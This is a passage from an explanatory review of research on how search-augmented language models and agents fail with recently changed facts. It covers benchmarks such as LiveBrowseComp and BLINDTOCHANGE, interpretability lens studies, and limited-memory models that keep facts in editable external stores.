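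Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, looked for the same problem in stronger models with live search. The best model, GPT-5.4, answered 70.1% of 144 difficult questions correctly. To diagnose failures by GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, they checked whether the search had returned the necessary evidence, then gave the model only the pages that support the correct answer. They attributed a failure to distraction if the model succeeded with only those pages but failed again when the other pages were added. Both models failed mainly because they misused evidence the search had found, most often because of distraction.

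Outdated pages were only part of the problem. GPT-5.4 mini scored 70.8% with just the supporting pages and 64.6% with outdated pages added, a loss of about nine questions. Its score fell to 55.6% when some of the added pages were instead newer but answered a slightly different question, such as one about the United States rather than the world. In an earlier test by Ouyang and colleagues, replacing an unhelpful passage with an outdated one lowered GPT-4o's score by 15.5 points. The two tests used different questions and contexts, so comparing them can't show how much the newer model has improved, but the results are consistent with models having become better at discarding old pages. Models recognize old pages partly by their dates. When Hu and colleagues swapped the dates of outdated and correct pages, accuracy fell by another 7.3 points.

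### Following the two answers through the layers

Models sometimes fail even when the right page is in the prompt. To find out why, Walters and colleagues examined the internal workings of gemma-4-31b, gpt-oss-20b and qwen3-8b while the models answered questions about transfers.

A language model processes text through a stack of layers, each of which adjusts a vector for every token. After the last layer, the model converts the last token's vector into a score, called a *logit*, for every token it could write next. The token with the highest logit is the most likely to come next.

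The *logit lens* applies that final conversion to an earlier layer, which gives a rough picture of which words the model would favour if it stopped there. The *Jacobian lens* also accounts for the later layers. It estimates how a small change in the vector at one layer would change the vector at the last layer, then converts the result into scores.

The researchers wrote two prompts for each player. Both start with a fact sheet that includes the player's old club, ask for the current one, and end with an unfinished sentence such as "Anthony Gordon plays for". The second also contains the player's current Wikipedia page. At the end of each prompt, the researchers read the scores of the old and current clubs in every layer. Subtracting each club's score without the page from its score with the page shows what the page changed.

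Gordon moved from Newcastle United to Barcelona. At layer 35 of qwen3-8b, the retrieved page raised Barcelona's score by 15.59 and lowered Newcastle's by 5.96, a relative gain of 21.55 for Barcelona, and the model answered "Barcelona". Given the same prompt, gpt-oss-20b still answered "Newcastle United".

The next table shows the average changes over the upper third of the layers, separately for prompts where the model gave the new club and prompts where it kept the old one. The scales differ between models, so the figures can be compared only within a model.

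| Model and lens | New club, answer updated | New club, old answer kept | Old club, answer updated | Old club, old answer kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-4-31b, logit | +19.03 | +5.67 | −21.19 | −0.48 |
| gemma-4-31b, Jacobian | +27.40 | +10.27 | −21.22 | +3.80 |
| gpt-oss-20b, logit | +2.34 | +0.92 | −2.39 | −0.81 |
| gpt-oss-20b, Jacobian | +2.46 | +1.29 | −2.59 | −0.43 |
| qwen3-8b, logit | +9.46 | +3.42 | −7.39 | −2.41 |
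| qwen3-8b, Jacobian | +12.49 | +5.13 | −8.12 | −1.87 |

In every failed group, the page raised the new club's score, even though the model still gave the old answer. The researchers conclude that the failures arise because the page doesn't lower the old club's score enough. In qwen3-8b and gpt-oss-20b, the new club was typically ahead early in the upper layers, and the old club overtook it in the last few. In gemma-4-31b, the old club rose first and stayed ahead.

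The evidence for this conclusion is strongest for gemma-4-31b, where the old club's score hardly fell, though that rests on nine failures. For the other two models, the evidence depends on the lens. Under the logit lens, the new club's rise and the old club's fall were both roughly a third of their size in the successful cases, which suggests that the page had a weaker effect overall. Only the Jacobian lens shows the old club's fall shrinking much more than the new club's rise, and the researchers warn that this lens is numerically unstable.

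The method also tracks only the first token of each distinctive word in a club's name. In a third to a half of the replies, the model began with some other token, such as "FC" or a formatting mark. The readings near the final layer still agreed with the model's answer about 85% of the time.

A more basic limitation is that the prompts make it hard to separate stored knowledge from retrieved text. The fact sheet mentions the old club, so the club's score may be high because it is in the prompt, because the model learned it in training, or both. A third prompt with the page but no mention of the old club would help tell these apart.

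### What a causal test would add

A lens shows which scores accompany a wrong answer, but not whether they cause it. Walters and colleagues did not use *activation patching*, which tests for a cause by running a model on two prompts, copying the vector at one layer from the first run into the second, and checking whether the second run's answer changes.

Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, applied the same method to a related problem with no retrieved page. They tested four models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on 8,746 changes of office-holder from Wikidata. Sometimes a model named the former holder when asked "Who is the head of state?" but favoured the newer one when the question began "As of" and a date, so its weights held both answers. Copying the last token's vector from the dated question into the undated one, at the most effective upper layer,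 changed the answer to the newer holder in 72% to 85% of these cases.

Adding the average difference between the vectors for dated and undated questions to the undated vectors brought out the newer answer in 29% to 62% of cases. A random change of the same size did so in 18% to 31%, so the direction of the change matters. But adding the difference at an early layer, where patching had almost no effect, worked at least as well. The layer where the two answers visibly cross may therefore not be the only place to make a correction, or the best one.

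A comparable test for conflicts with a retrieved page could start from a prompt on which qwen3-8b keeps the old club, then copy in vectors from a run whose fact sheet omits the old club. If patching the last few layers changes the answer to the new club, but patching them with vectors from an unrelated prompt doesn't, the crossover in those layers contributes to the failure. Separate runs that lower the old club's score or raise the new club's by the same amount would test whether weak suppression is the real problem.

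Even a successful patch might not generalise. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) describes an experiment on attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of the text to another. Heads that had seemed to specialise in stored knowledge or in supplied text switched roles when the strength of the conflict between the two changed slightly.

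## Agents with web search: do they look things up or confirm what they remember?

In the tests on transferred footballers, every prompt named the player whose club the model had to give. A search agent, which is a model that writes its own queries and decides when to stop, often gets a question that doesn't name anyone. The agent then has to guess what to search for, and a good guess may already be the answer. If so, it is only using the web to check its memory, and its score is weak evidence of how well it would handle facts newer than its training.

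In *LiveBrowseComp*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how often search agents confirm what they remember instead of looking things up. They began with BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions that OpenAI published in 2025 and that developers now use to compare search agents. Its writers picked each answer first, then wrote clues that are hard to search for. One question asks for the name of a learning institution and gives clues such as a three-day event it held in 2002 and a graduation ceremony in 2003. All the clues are old facts, so a model might remember enough to recognise the institution without searching.

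### Solving search questions without search

Fan and colleagues tested six 2026 models without search tools, giving each four tries at every question. They counted a question as solved if at least one try was right (pass@4). MiniMax M2.5, an open Chinese model, solved 44.5% of BrowseComp. Across BrowseComp, a Chinese counterpart and two sets of hard general questions, the six models averaged 38.9%.

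A model with a pass@4 of 44.5% could be right on anywhere from 11% to 44.5% of its individual tries, so a user who asks once will probably see a lower score. Pass@4 still suits this purpose, because an agent that produces the right answer once in four tries can confirm it by searching.

Fan and colleagues next tested what an agent does when it can search but can't find support for an answer. They used BrowseComp-Plus, a version of BrowseComp with 830 questions and a fixed store of about 100,000 documents. People have labelled the documents that support each answer, about six per question. The researchers removed all of these, leaving only irrelevant documents and ones that look relevant but don't help. The search tool worked as before.

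All six models did worse with this search tool than with none. Average pass@4 fell from 26.1% closed-book to 6.2%. MiniMax M2.5, the strongest of the six without tools, solved only 8.0% of the questions with the search tool.

More than half of every model's search queries were its own, meaning that their key information first appeared in the model's reasoning and not in a search result. This share rose above 60% in the later rounds. When a search returned a supporting document, the document's content appeared in the model's reasoning or answer within the next three rounds only 25% to 32% of the time.

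### Confirming a guess or losing it

Fan and colleagues conclude that agents mostly propose answers from memory and search for support, and that this fails when there is no support to find. They call this *intrinsic knowledge dependence*. A simpler explanation of the fall from 26.1% to 6.2% is that the remaining documents misled the models. Some of these documents match several of a question's clues, and a model that starts with the right answer may drop it for a wrong one it has just read about. *The Distracting Effect* (2025) reports that such passages can harm answers even when a relevant passage is also in the prompt.

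The instructions differed too. The closed-book prompt told models to make their best educated guess when uncertain, while the default search prompt told them to cross-check sources and avoid unsupported speculation. This encouraged models to give a correct but unsupported guess in the closed-book condition and withhold it in the search condition.

Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026), in *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, provide some evidence that models withhold answers in this situation. They re-asked BrowseComp-Plus questions that a model had answered wrongly closed-book, with different documents in the prompt and no search tool. The table shows how often each model declined to answer.

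| Model | No documents | On-topic documents without the answer | Documents with the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 8.5% | 57.8% | 1.3% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 2.0% | 41.8% | 1.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 29.0% | 31.9% | 2.4% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 1.5% | 0.6% | 0.0% |

On-topic documents without the answer made Gemma and Qwen far more likely to decline. The conditions aren't fully matched, because every prompt without documents also suggested a wrong answer, while a quarter of the prompts with documents didn't. Gemma still declined more than 50% of the time when the prompts with no suggestion are left out. Declining did no harm in this test, since the models had been wrong to begin with, but it would have lost correct answers in the test by Fan and colleagues. Nemotron hardly ever declined, so this tendency depends on the model.

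A web-search agent can fail because pages mislead it or because it declines to answer. *From Crawled to Published* breaks down 63 failures by one such agent on BrowseComp-Plus questions. The agent declined to answer in 33 cases and named the wrong person, place or work in the other 30, citing a source each time.

Fan and colleagues didn't test the models with an empty text store, which would help to separate the explanations. If models still scored 26% when every search returned nothing, the misleading documents would be the cause of the drop. If their scores still fell to about 6%, the cause would be the instructions or a reluctance to answer without support.

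#### What the complete store adds

If agents only confirmed what they remembered, search could not raise their scores far above closed-book levels. In *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, Liu and Zhu (2026) tested three of the same models on BrowseComp-Plus with the full document collection and the same text-encoding model.

| Model | Closed-book, best of four tries | Supporting documents removed, best of four tries | Complete store, one try |
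|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.1 | 23.3% | 9.4% | 74.1% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.5% | 2.3% | 69.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 22.5% | 7.0% | 68.6% |

The last column comes from a different study with its own search set-up, so small differences would not be meaningful. But the gaps are 44 to 51 points, even though the closed-book models had four tries and the searching models had one. So for a large share of the questions, search led the agents to answers they hadn't produced from memory.

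Liu and Zhu also found that, across six agents, accuracy correlated almost perfectly with the share of supporting documents found in the first 25 searches (0.99) but hardly at all with the amount of text the agents read (0.16). On the same question, agents were usually right when they found the decisive documents and almost never right when they missed them. The agents could still be guessing and then checking, because a correct guess gives an agent better search terms, which make the right page easier to find.

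Pagadala and colleagues put the correct answer into the conversation as an uncertain guess before the agent began to search. The guess helped the agents find the decisive documents, and the share Nemotron found rose from 24.6% to 35.2%. But even with the full store available, both agents failed to keep the correct guess in more than half of their runs. Qwen ended with the right answer in 46% of runs, up from 29% without the guess, and Nemotron in 34%, up from 13%.

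Some agents also fail to finish. When the researchers gave Nemotron the decisive passage at the start, in 19 of 51 runs it still kept searching until its 20-round limit and gave no answer. An agent that never finds support has even more reason to keep searching.

The figures on queries are weaker evidence that agents depend on memory than they seem. A search term that comes from a model's reasoning may be something the model inferred from a page it just read. With about six supporting documents per question, an agent that has learned a fact from one may never mention another. Liu and Zhu found that agents retrieved 52% to 79% of the decisive documents on average, and that accuracy was only 5 to 14 points below those percentages. If agents ignored most of the evidence they found, the gap should be wider.

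### Questions that depend on the last 90 days

To keep models from relying on memory, Fan and colleagues wrote a benchmark, LiveBrowseComp, with 335 questions that each depend on something published in the 90 days before they built it. They drew events from six continually updated databases covering world news, films and television, video games, software vulnerabilities, sports results and earthquakes. A program kept only obscure events, such as films with few votes and no box-office income. It also dropped facts that might still change within the 90 days, such as a film's total earnings or the standings in a league.

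Annotators turned the remaining events into puzzles in the style of BrowseComp. One puzzle is to name an art film about diaspora and the search for home, directed by its lead actor. Two companies produced it, one named after a 1970s budgeting method in which every cycle starts from zero. The answer is *Where do I go from Here?*, an eight-minute film released in March 2026.

Three other people then searched for the answer to each question, and the question was rejected if any of them found it within 30 minutes. Verifiers looked for older pages that could replace the recent ones and rejected questions that didn't need recent information. Four models with search proposed alternative answers, and the verifiers checked by hand whether any of these also fit the question.

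The benchmark requires each question to include a recent clue, but the answer can be older. In one question, a software flaw disclosed in 2026 leads to an older flaw in an email marketing tool, and the answer is the year of the older flaw, 2020. The benchmark therefore tests whether an agent can use new facts to find an answer, which is not quite the same as reporting those facts.

All the models Fan and colleagues tested scored below 2% closed-book, so at most six of the 335 questions were within reach of memory. These are the results with search, averaged over four tries:

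| Model | BrowseComp | LiveBrowseComp | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed 2.0 | 77.3% | 41.5% | 35.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.1% | 43.2% | 28.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.3% | 41.4% | 27.9 |
| GLM 5.1 | 68.0% | 33.9% | 34.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.0% | 40.0% | 27.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 62.4% | 31.7% | 30.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 61.4% | 38.3% | 23.1 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 60.6% | 30.5% | 30.1 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 60.4% | 28.0% | 32.4 |
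| GLM 5.0 | 59.0% | 28.5% | 30.5 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 51.4% | 37.6% | 13.8 |

With search, these agents still answered 28.0% to 43.2% of the questions, nearly all of which they couldn't answer without it. So search does work for facts outside a model's memory, but much less often than BrowseComp scores of 51.4% to 77.3% suggest.

#### How much of the fall is lost memory?

Fan and colleagues attribute the fall to the loss of stored knowledge, mainly because people found the two benchmarks about equally hard. A separate group of annotators, who had to spend at least two hours on a question before giving up, solved 30% of the BrowseComp questions and 31% of the new ones, and took about as long on both.

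The number of searches supports this account. The agents finished a noticeable cluster of BrowseComp questions after very few searches, as one would expect if they already suspected the answer. On LiveBrowseComp, that cluster mostly disappears.

Lost memory does not seem to explain the whole fall, because models that answered more questions from memory did not consistently fall further. On the closed-book test with BrowseComp-Plus, MiniMax M2.5 solved 44.5% of the questions and GLM 5.1 solved 23.3%, yet MiniMax M2.5 fell slightly less (32.4 points against 34.1). Questions that are equally hard for people may also be unequally hard for models. A three-month-old page about an obscure film may rank poorly in the one search service that all the agents used, while a person can try other ways of finding it.

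Much of the change in ranking comes from one model, DeepSeek v3.2, which rose from last place to sixth. The rank correlation between the two benchmarks, calculated from the published scores, is about 0.77 for all eleven models (Fan and colleagues report 0.74) and 0.92 without DeepSeek v3.2. With 335 questions, each score has a margin of error of up to five points, so GPT-5.4's lead over Seed 2.0 is weak evidence that it performs better.

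The benchmark's facts date from before June 2026, the stated cutoff of Claude Fable 5.2, so a fair test of that model would need new questions.

### Changes that the request doesn't mention

BrowseComp and LiveBrowseComp questions specify what to find, however obscurely, but many everyday requests don't. Someone planning a trip to Normandy may ask for an itinerary without knowing that the Bayeux Tapestry Museum is closed until October 2027. Gemini 3.1 Pro found out about the closure when asked whether the museum would be open, but when asked for a five-day itinerary, it listed the museum as an afternoon stop.

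Phukan, Goyal and Pruthi (2026), in *BLINDTOCHANGE*, built a benchmark around this difference. They used Wikidata to collect 2,078 deaths and 751 departures from office that occurred between February and June 2026. For each one, a model wrote a direct question about the change and recommendation requests that the person would once have been an obvious answer to.

| Change | Direct question | Indirect request |
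|---|---|---|
| Tony Hoare died on 5 March 2026 | Is he alive? | Which veteran British computer scientists could write a foreword for a book on programming languages? |
| Anne Hidalgo left office as mayor of Paris on 28 March 2026 | Is she the mayor? | Which leaders of major European capitals could sign a pledge on the "15-minute city"? |

All of these are changed facts. An indirect answer passes if it doesn't recommend the person in a way that depends on the old fact. For example, an answer can mention Hoare's work but can't suggest inviting him.

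A model can leave Hoare out by chance, so Phukan and colleagues gave each model every request three times without search and kept the request for that model only if all three answers recommended the person. If a model always names Hoare from memory but stops naming him once it can search, the search is the likely reason.

The filter also protects against training data that runs past the stated cutoff. A model that had learned of the death in training would probably not recommend the person all three times, so the filter would remove the request.

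Some omissions still happen by chance. If a model names the person in 80% of its answers, the request passes the filter with a probability of 0.8³, or about 51%, and the next answer still omits the person one time in five. Search results also bring in other names, which can push the person off the list even if the search finds nothing about a death. Both effects raise the indirect scores, so agents probably detect changes somewhat less often than the scores suggest.

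#### What the agents found and what they missed

Phukan and colleagues tested eight models at low and high reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model works through a problem before answering. They ran the models with their providers' own search tools, where these existed, and also ran all of them in a common set-up with the same search service. Each score comes from up to 200 requests.

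At high effort, the agents could nearly always find a death when asked about it directly, with at least 96.5% accuracy in 13 of the 14 combinations of model and search tool. Accuracy was much lower on the indirect requests. The table gives the median drop in points.

| | Low effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths, provider's own search | 40.5 | 27.5 |
| Deaths, common search | 42.5 | 21.8 |
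| Departures from office, provider's own search | 18.7 | 15.0 |
| Departures from office, common search | 13.0 | 8.2 |

Scores varied widely around the median. With its own search tool at high effort, GPT-5.4 got 92.0% of the indirect requests about deaths right, only 8 points below its direct score. Claude Opus 4.7 got 69.0% and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Pro 34.5%. Filtering left different requests for different models, so these scores aren't a strict ranking.

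Because the common set-up recorded every query, Phukan and colleagues could sort the failures by cause. In 13 of 15 configurations, at least 75% of the failures on deaths came from agents that made no search or only searches that couldn't have revealed the death. In the median configuration, half of the failures on departures from office came from agents that never explicitly asked whether the person still held the post. One of the researchers checked samples of the cause labels and agreed with 98% of them for deaths and 81% for departures from office.

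In the common set-up, the prompt gave the model the current date and its training cutoff, and told it to search before answering if a fact might have changed. Phukan and colleagues suggest that models check who holds an office more readily because officeholders change regularly, whereas nothing in a request for a foreword hints that the author may have died.

Agents that did check could still go wrong. DeepSeek V4 Pro had to suggest guest curators for a show of vintage racing cars and considered the engine builder Ed Iskenderian, who had died on 4 February 2026. It searched for "Ed Iskenderian alive 2025", found stories about his 104th birthday, and recommended him. In a few cases, as in the PayPal and football tests, the agent gave an outdated answer even though it had retrieved a current page. GLM 5.1, for example, recommended the former quarterback Craig Morton after its search had returned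 his obituary.

### When models decide to search

Higher effort helped mainly because it made models search. On requests about deaths, it cut failures without a relevant search by an average of 28.9 points across the seven models that Phukan and colleagues could compare, and indirect accuracy rose by 28.1 points. They also gave five of the models the same 200 requests about deaths in the common set-up. At low effort, GPT-5.4 did not search on 58.5% of them and scored 26.0%. At high effort, it searched on 97.5% and scored 90.5%. Claude Opus 4.7, which was tested only on its own set of requests, did not search on 23% of the ones about deaths even at high effort. When it made at least two searches, it was right 78% of the time, about as often as the others.

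Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026), in *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, studied what makes a model decide to search, using 400 multiple-choice questions. Half came from news articles of 17 and 18 November 2025, after the models' cutoffs as far as the researchers knew, such as which precious metal fell by 3,900 rupees per 10 grams in New Delhi on 18 November. The other half are general knowledge, such as which agreement regulates the trade in conventional arms. A sensible model would look up the metal and answer the treaty question from memory.

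The study covers five small commercial models with their vendors' search tools. The search records are plausible for three of them. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the program recorded a search every time, whether or not one took place, and the researchers couldn't verify the count for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

| Share of questions on which the model searched | News, with a time word | News, without a time word | General knowledge |
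|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 98% | 82% | 1% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 99% | 77% | 1% |
| Mistral Small | 34% | 2% | 0% |

Time words, such as a year, "November", "recent" or "current", appeared in 117 of the 200 news questions and in one of the general ones. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast seem to tell the two kinds of question apart, since they usually searched for news even without a time word. But they also rely partly on the wording, and a request for someone to write a foreword contains no such cue.

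Mistral Small often indicated that it lacked the information to answer a question but didn't search for it. It didn't search on 152 of the 191 news questions with usable results, and on 90 of those it chose "Not enough information to answer". When it did search, it was right on 38 of 39 questions.

Pathirage and Srijomkwan stress that these results are preliminary. They ran each question once per condition, and a language model wrote the questions, some of which have wrong answers in the key. Their standard instructions discouraged searching except for current or obscure information, but a coding error kept GPT-5 mini from receiving them. This may partly explain its higher search rate, though Grok did receive the instructions and searched almost as often.

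Telling agents to search every time brings errors of its own. Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, tested nine models with and without search. Search raised average accuracy on answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%, but on unanswerable ones, such as who won the 2030 World Cup, the rate at which models correctly declined fell from 54.7% to 47.7%. Pagadala and colleagues found that models declined more often after reading unhelpful documents. Both results can be true, because Pagadala and colleagues used only questions that had answers and excluded any that a model declined at the start.

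Search also doubled the cost of each correct response, counting both the text a model reads and writes and the price of its searches. For the reasoning model o4-mini, accuracy on answerable questions stopped improving after about seven searches, while correct refusals kept declining with further searches.

Even an agent that runs more searches has to know what to check. A speaker recommendation assumes that the person is alive without saying so, so the agent must recognise that assumption and check it for every candidate and every replacement. Phukan and colleagues expect that an instruction to verify everything would help but scale badly, though they haven't tested this. They suggest combining such checks with regular updates to the model's weights. A model trained on text about someone's failing health may be more likely to look up whether the person is still alive.

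## Models built to keep facts outside their weights

Every system described so far adds a text store to a reader that has already memorised many facts, including some that are now out of date. A few research groups have tried to prevent this with models that look facts up from the start and keep as few as possible in their weights. If this works, the answer to a question about a changed fact can come only from the store, so updating the store is enough to update the answer.

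### Predicting each word from stored examples

An early step in this direction is the nearest-neighbour language model, or kNN-LM, which Khandelwal and colleagues introduced in 2020. It takes an ordinary trained model and runs it over a collection of text. For every position in the text, the store gets one entry, which pairs the model's vector for the words so far with the word that came next. When the model later writes something, a program finds the k stored vectors nearest to the current one. Each of these entries votes for its own next word, and nearer entries count for more. The final probability mixes the vote with the model's own prediction:

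p = λ · p_store + (1 − λ) · p_model

Suppose, with invented figures, that the model alone completes "The chief executive of PayPal is" with "Alex" at a probability of 0.70 and "Enrique" at 0.01. If k is 3, the three nearest entries all come from old articles and continue with "Alex". If λ, the weight given to retrieval, is 0.25, the combined probability of "Alex" is 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.70 ≈ 0.78.

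Somebody then runs the model over two articles about Enrique Lores's appointment and adds the entries to the store. The two entries for "Enrique" lie at distances of 0.2 and 0.4 from the current vector, and the nearest old entry, for "Alex", lies at 1.0. An entry's weight is e raised to minus its distance, which gives 0.82, 0.67 and 0.37. "Enrique" therefore gets (0.82 + 0.67) / 1.86 = 0.80 of the total weight, and "Alex" gets 0.20.

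| Next word | Model alone | Old store, λ = 0.25 | New entries added, λ = 0.25 | New entries added, λ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alex | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.40 |
| Enrique | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.49 |

Two new entries raised the probability of "Enrique" from 0.01 to 0.21 without any training, but at λ = 0.25 "Alex" is still more likely because the model's weights favour it. According to *From Lookups to Lessons* (Han, He and colleagues, 2026), the new word overtakes the old one only when the store's lead for the new word, multiplied by λ, exceeds the model's lead for the old word, multiplied by 1 − λ. Here that requires a λ above about 0.53. Even if every old entry is deleted, so that the store gives all its probability to "Enrique", λ must exceed 0.41. But λ applies to every word the model writes, so a high value also lets the store override predictions that were already right.

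The store is also large and slow to search. An uncompressed entry for a seven-billion-parameter model takes about eight kilobytes, and Han and colleagues needed 602 GiB for about 1/64 of English Wikipedia, including an index and some training data derived from the store. Lu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture-of-Memories*, used compression to fit 50 million entries into 3.2 GB, but searching the store before every token still cut the speed of a seven-billion-parameter model from 53 tokens a second to nine.

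Han and colleagues avoid the search by training an extra network offline to make the corrections that retrieved text would have produced. This raised the average F1 on five question sets from 32.83 to 34.48. The method also puts the facts back into weights, so each new fact needs more training.

### Looking facts up while the model learns

Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, change what the model learns in the first place. Their limited-memory models train from scratch on about three billion tokens of Wikipedia, to which another model has added database lookups. An annotated sentence looks roughly like this:

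Napoleon was born on (look up: Napoleon, birth date → August 15, 1769) August 15, 1769.

The loss, the quantity that training reduces, leaves out the value that the lookup returns:

loss = − Σ m_t · log p(token t | earlier tokens)

with m_t equal to 0 for the returned value and the marker that closes the lookup, and 1 for everything else. The model gets practice in writing the query and in continuing the sentence once the date is in front of it. The loss does count the second mention of the date, in the sentence itself, but by then the model only has to copy it. Atlas also practised with retrieved text, but its reader began as an ordinary T5 model with facts already in its weights.

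GPT-4o annotated a small sample of documents, and a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained on that sample annotated the rest. The annotations also became the database of 54.6 million triples. When the finished model writes a query, a program inserts the value of the most similar triple, or the word "unknown" if nothing is similar enough.

The same Cornell group's later model, *Co-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), no longer writes out a query. It writes a single marker where it needs a fact, and its internal vector at that point serves as the query. The store pairs such vectors with short stretches of text, each linked to its source document. For training, another model writes a question for every fact in the training text. Training then matches each marker's vector to the vector of its question, much as Karpukhin and colleagues matched questions to passages. As in kNN-LM, the keys are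 the model's own vectors, but the store has entries only where the text states a fact. Wikipedia's three billion tokens produced about 240 million entries, or one for every 12 or 13 tokens. People can read and edit the entries.

### Changing, deleting and adding entries

Zhao and colleagues tested changed entries on MQuAKE-Remastered, a benchmark that replaces some facts with invented ones and asks questions that depend on several facts at once. With the edited database, their 382-million-parameter model gave the new answer to 69.6% of 1,000 questions. The best competing method, using a seven-billion-parameter model, scored 61.8%, a figure they took from an earlier paper. Because the changes were invented, no model could have learned the new values in training. The test also made lookups easy, because the researchers had fine-tuned their model on 5,334 examples from the same benchmark and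 used the benchmark's own complete set of triples as the database.

To test deletion, they used TOFU, a set of 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors. They trained models on the whole set, then removed the database entries behind 5% of it. A statistical test found no significant difference between the result and a model that had never trained on the removed part (p = 0.31 for a version based on Llama 3.2 1B, where anything above 0.05 passes). NPO, a leading method that makes a model forget by training it further, also passed, at 0.14, but a measure of the model's general usefulness fell from 0.60 to 0.45. The limited-memory model kept a score of 0.55.

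This kind of test can't show where a surviving answer comes from. Raeesi and Roed (2026), in *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models*, looked for the source in the released 382-million-parameter model. They asked about each fact with the full database, after deleting the fact, and after also disabling lookups. The model produced the deleted answer from its weights in 0.11% of 12,228 deletions.

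With lookups on, the model recovered more of the deleted answers, 0.7% with the released database and 13.6% with the hardest of the small databases that Raeesi and Roed built. In one of these, they deleted the entry naming Washington, D.C. as the capital of the United States, but another entry gave the "Seat of Government" of the "Government of United States". The lookup found that entry, and the model answered "Washington, D.C." The same could presumably happen with a changed fact. Replacing the entry for PayPal's chief executive would not change any entry that lists PayPal under Alex Chriss's jobs. Even a model with no facts in its weights depends on somebody finding every affected entry, and ERASE, the self-correcting store, also failed most often at this step.

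Adding entries worked well in the one large test. Feldman and colleagues expanded the store of an already trained model from 240 million Wikipedia entries to 2.2 billion, most of them from web pages. The model's perplexity on 895 held-out web documents fell substantially. On Simple English Wikipedia, whose facts the smaller store already covered, perplexity rose only slightly, so the extra entries did little harm to the lookups.

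However, the added entries came from text on which the model had trained. The tests by Zhao and colleagues and the main experiments in *Co-LMLM* use no facts newer than the training text. Adding such facts would take little compute, just one pass each of the annotating model and the language model over the new pages. So far, the evidence that this would update the model's answers comes from invented changes and a store of text the model had already seen.

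### How much stays in the weights

If a limited-memory model kept all facts outside its weights, it would do no better than guessing with its store switched off. The table compares the model in that condition with an ordinary model of the same size trained on the same text. In T-REx, the model fills in the missing end of a factual sentence. TriviaQA is a set of trivia questions, and FactScore is the percentage of claims in generated biographies that a reference source supports.

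| Model and test | Ordinary model | Limited memory, store on | Limited memory, store off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, 382M, T-REx | 52.0 | 58.1 | 38.5 |
| Zhao and colleagues, 382M, FactScore | 14.0 | 31.9 | 12.8 |
| Feldman and colleagues, 360M, Wikipedia, TriviaQA | 7.5 | 31.4 | 6.0 |
| Feldman and colleagues, 360M, web text, TriviaQA | 18.6 | 36.9 | 9.2 |
| Feldman and colleagues, 360M, web text, T-REx | 50.5 | 54.5 | 33.3 |
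| Feldman and colleagues, 360M, web text, FactScore | 11.9 | 33.3 | 16.2 |

The fall from the third column to the fourth shows that these models get much of their factual accuracy from the store. Comparing them with the ordinary model is more informative about the weights, and the results are mixed. On T-REx, both limited-memory models keep between two thirds and three quarters of the ordinary model's score. Some of that must be guessing, because a typical item begins "Jaideep Sahni (born 1968) is an Indian" and the answer is "actor". The Wikipedia model's 6.0% on TriviaQA is weak evidence that the training kept facts out of the weights, because a model this small learns few such facts anyway, and the ordinary version scores only 7.5%. The web-text model is a better test. It scores 9.2% and its ordinary version scores 18.6%, so the training seems to have kept out about half of that accuracy.

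These results are hard to reconcile with the audit's 0.11%, but the questions differed and the store was switched off differently. Feldman and colleagues prevented their model from starting a lookup, so it had to answer unaided. In the audit, a disabled lookup returned "unknown", which probably discouraged the model from answering even when it could have. The 0.11% may therefore be too low an estimate of what the weights hold.

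Sample outputs show models filling gaps from their weights. In a biography of the footballer Ko Itakura, the 382-million-parameter model looked up the manager under whom Itakura became a regular player. The database returned "Japan national team", but the model wrote "Shinji Ono".

When a lookup returns the right fact, the model nearly always uses it. Feldman and colleagues examined their web-text model's errors on PopQA, a set of questions about mostly obscure subjects. Most errors came from retrieving the wrong fact and fewer from not looking anything up. The model rarely misused a fact it had retrieved. This differs from the search models that gave a footballer's old club even with the current page in their input. However, PopQA does not test changed facts, so there was seldom an old value to interfere.

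### What the design costs

So far these models have lost no measurable fluency. The 360-million-parameter Wikipedia model had a perplexity of 10.5 on Simple English Wikipedia, against 14.0 for its ordinary counterpart. On five tests of language understanding, the 382-million-parameter model of Zhao and colleagues averaged 37.8% and its counterpart 37.7%. But random guessing scores 30.7% on those tests, so they could not have shown a large loss. Nobody has yet trained a limited-memory model from scratch that is large enough to reason usefully, and it is unclear whether a large model could reason well about subjects on which its weights hold few facts.

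Training with lookups took 1.72 times as many operations as ordinary training because the lookups lengthen the text. Annotating the corpus also took more operations than ordinary training, bringing the total to about 3.2 times the usual amount. The finished model took 2.2 times as long per token as an ordinary model. Feldman and colleagues save some of that time by dropping the written query.

Zhao and colleagues also tried moving only some of the facts out of the weights, starting with those that are hardest for an ordinary model to learn. In a 176-million-parameter model, moving half of the facts raised FactScore from 10.1 to 26.1, and moving all of them raised it to 30.6. Most of the benefit thus came from rare facts, so a designer could leave common ones in the weights. But common facts can also change publicly, as when a large country gets a new leader, and those left in the weights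 would then be out of date.

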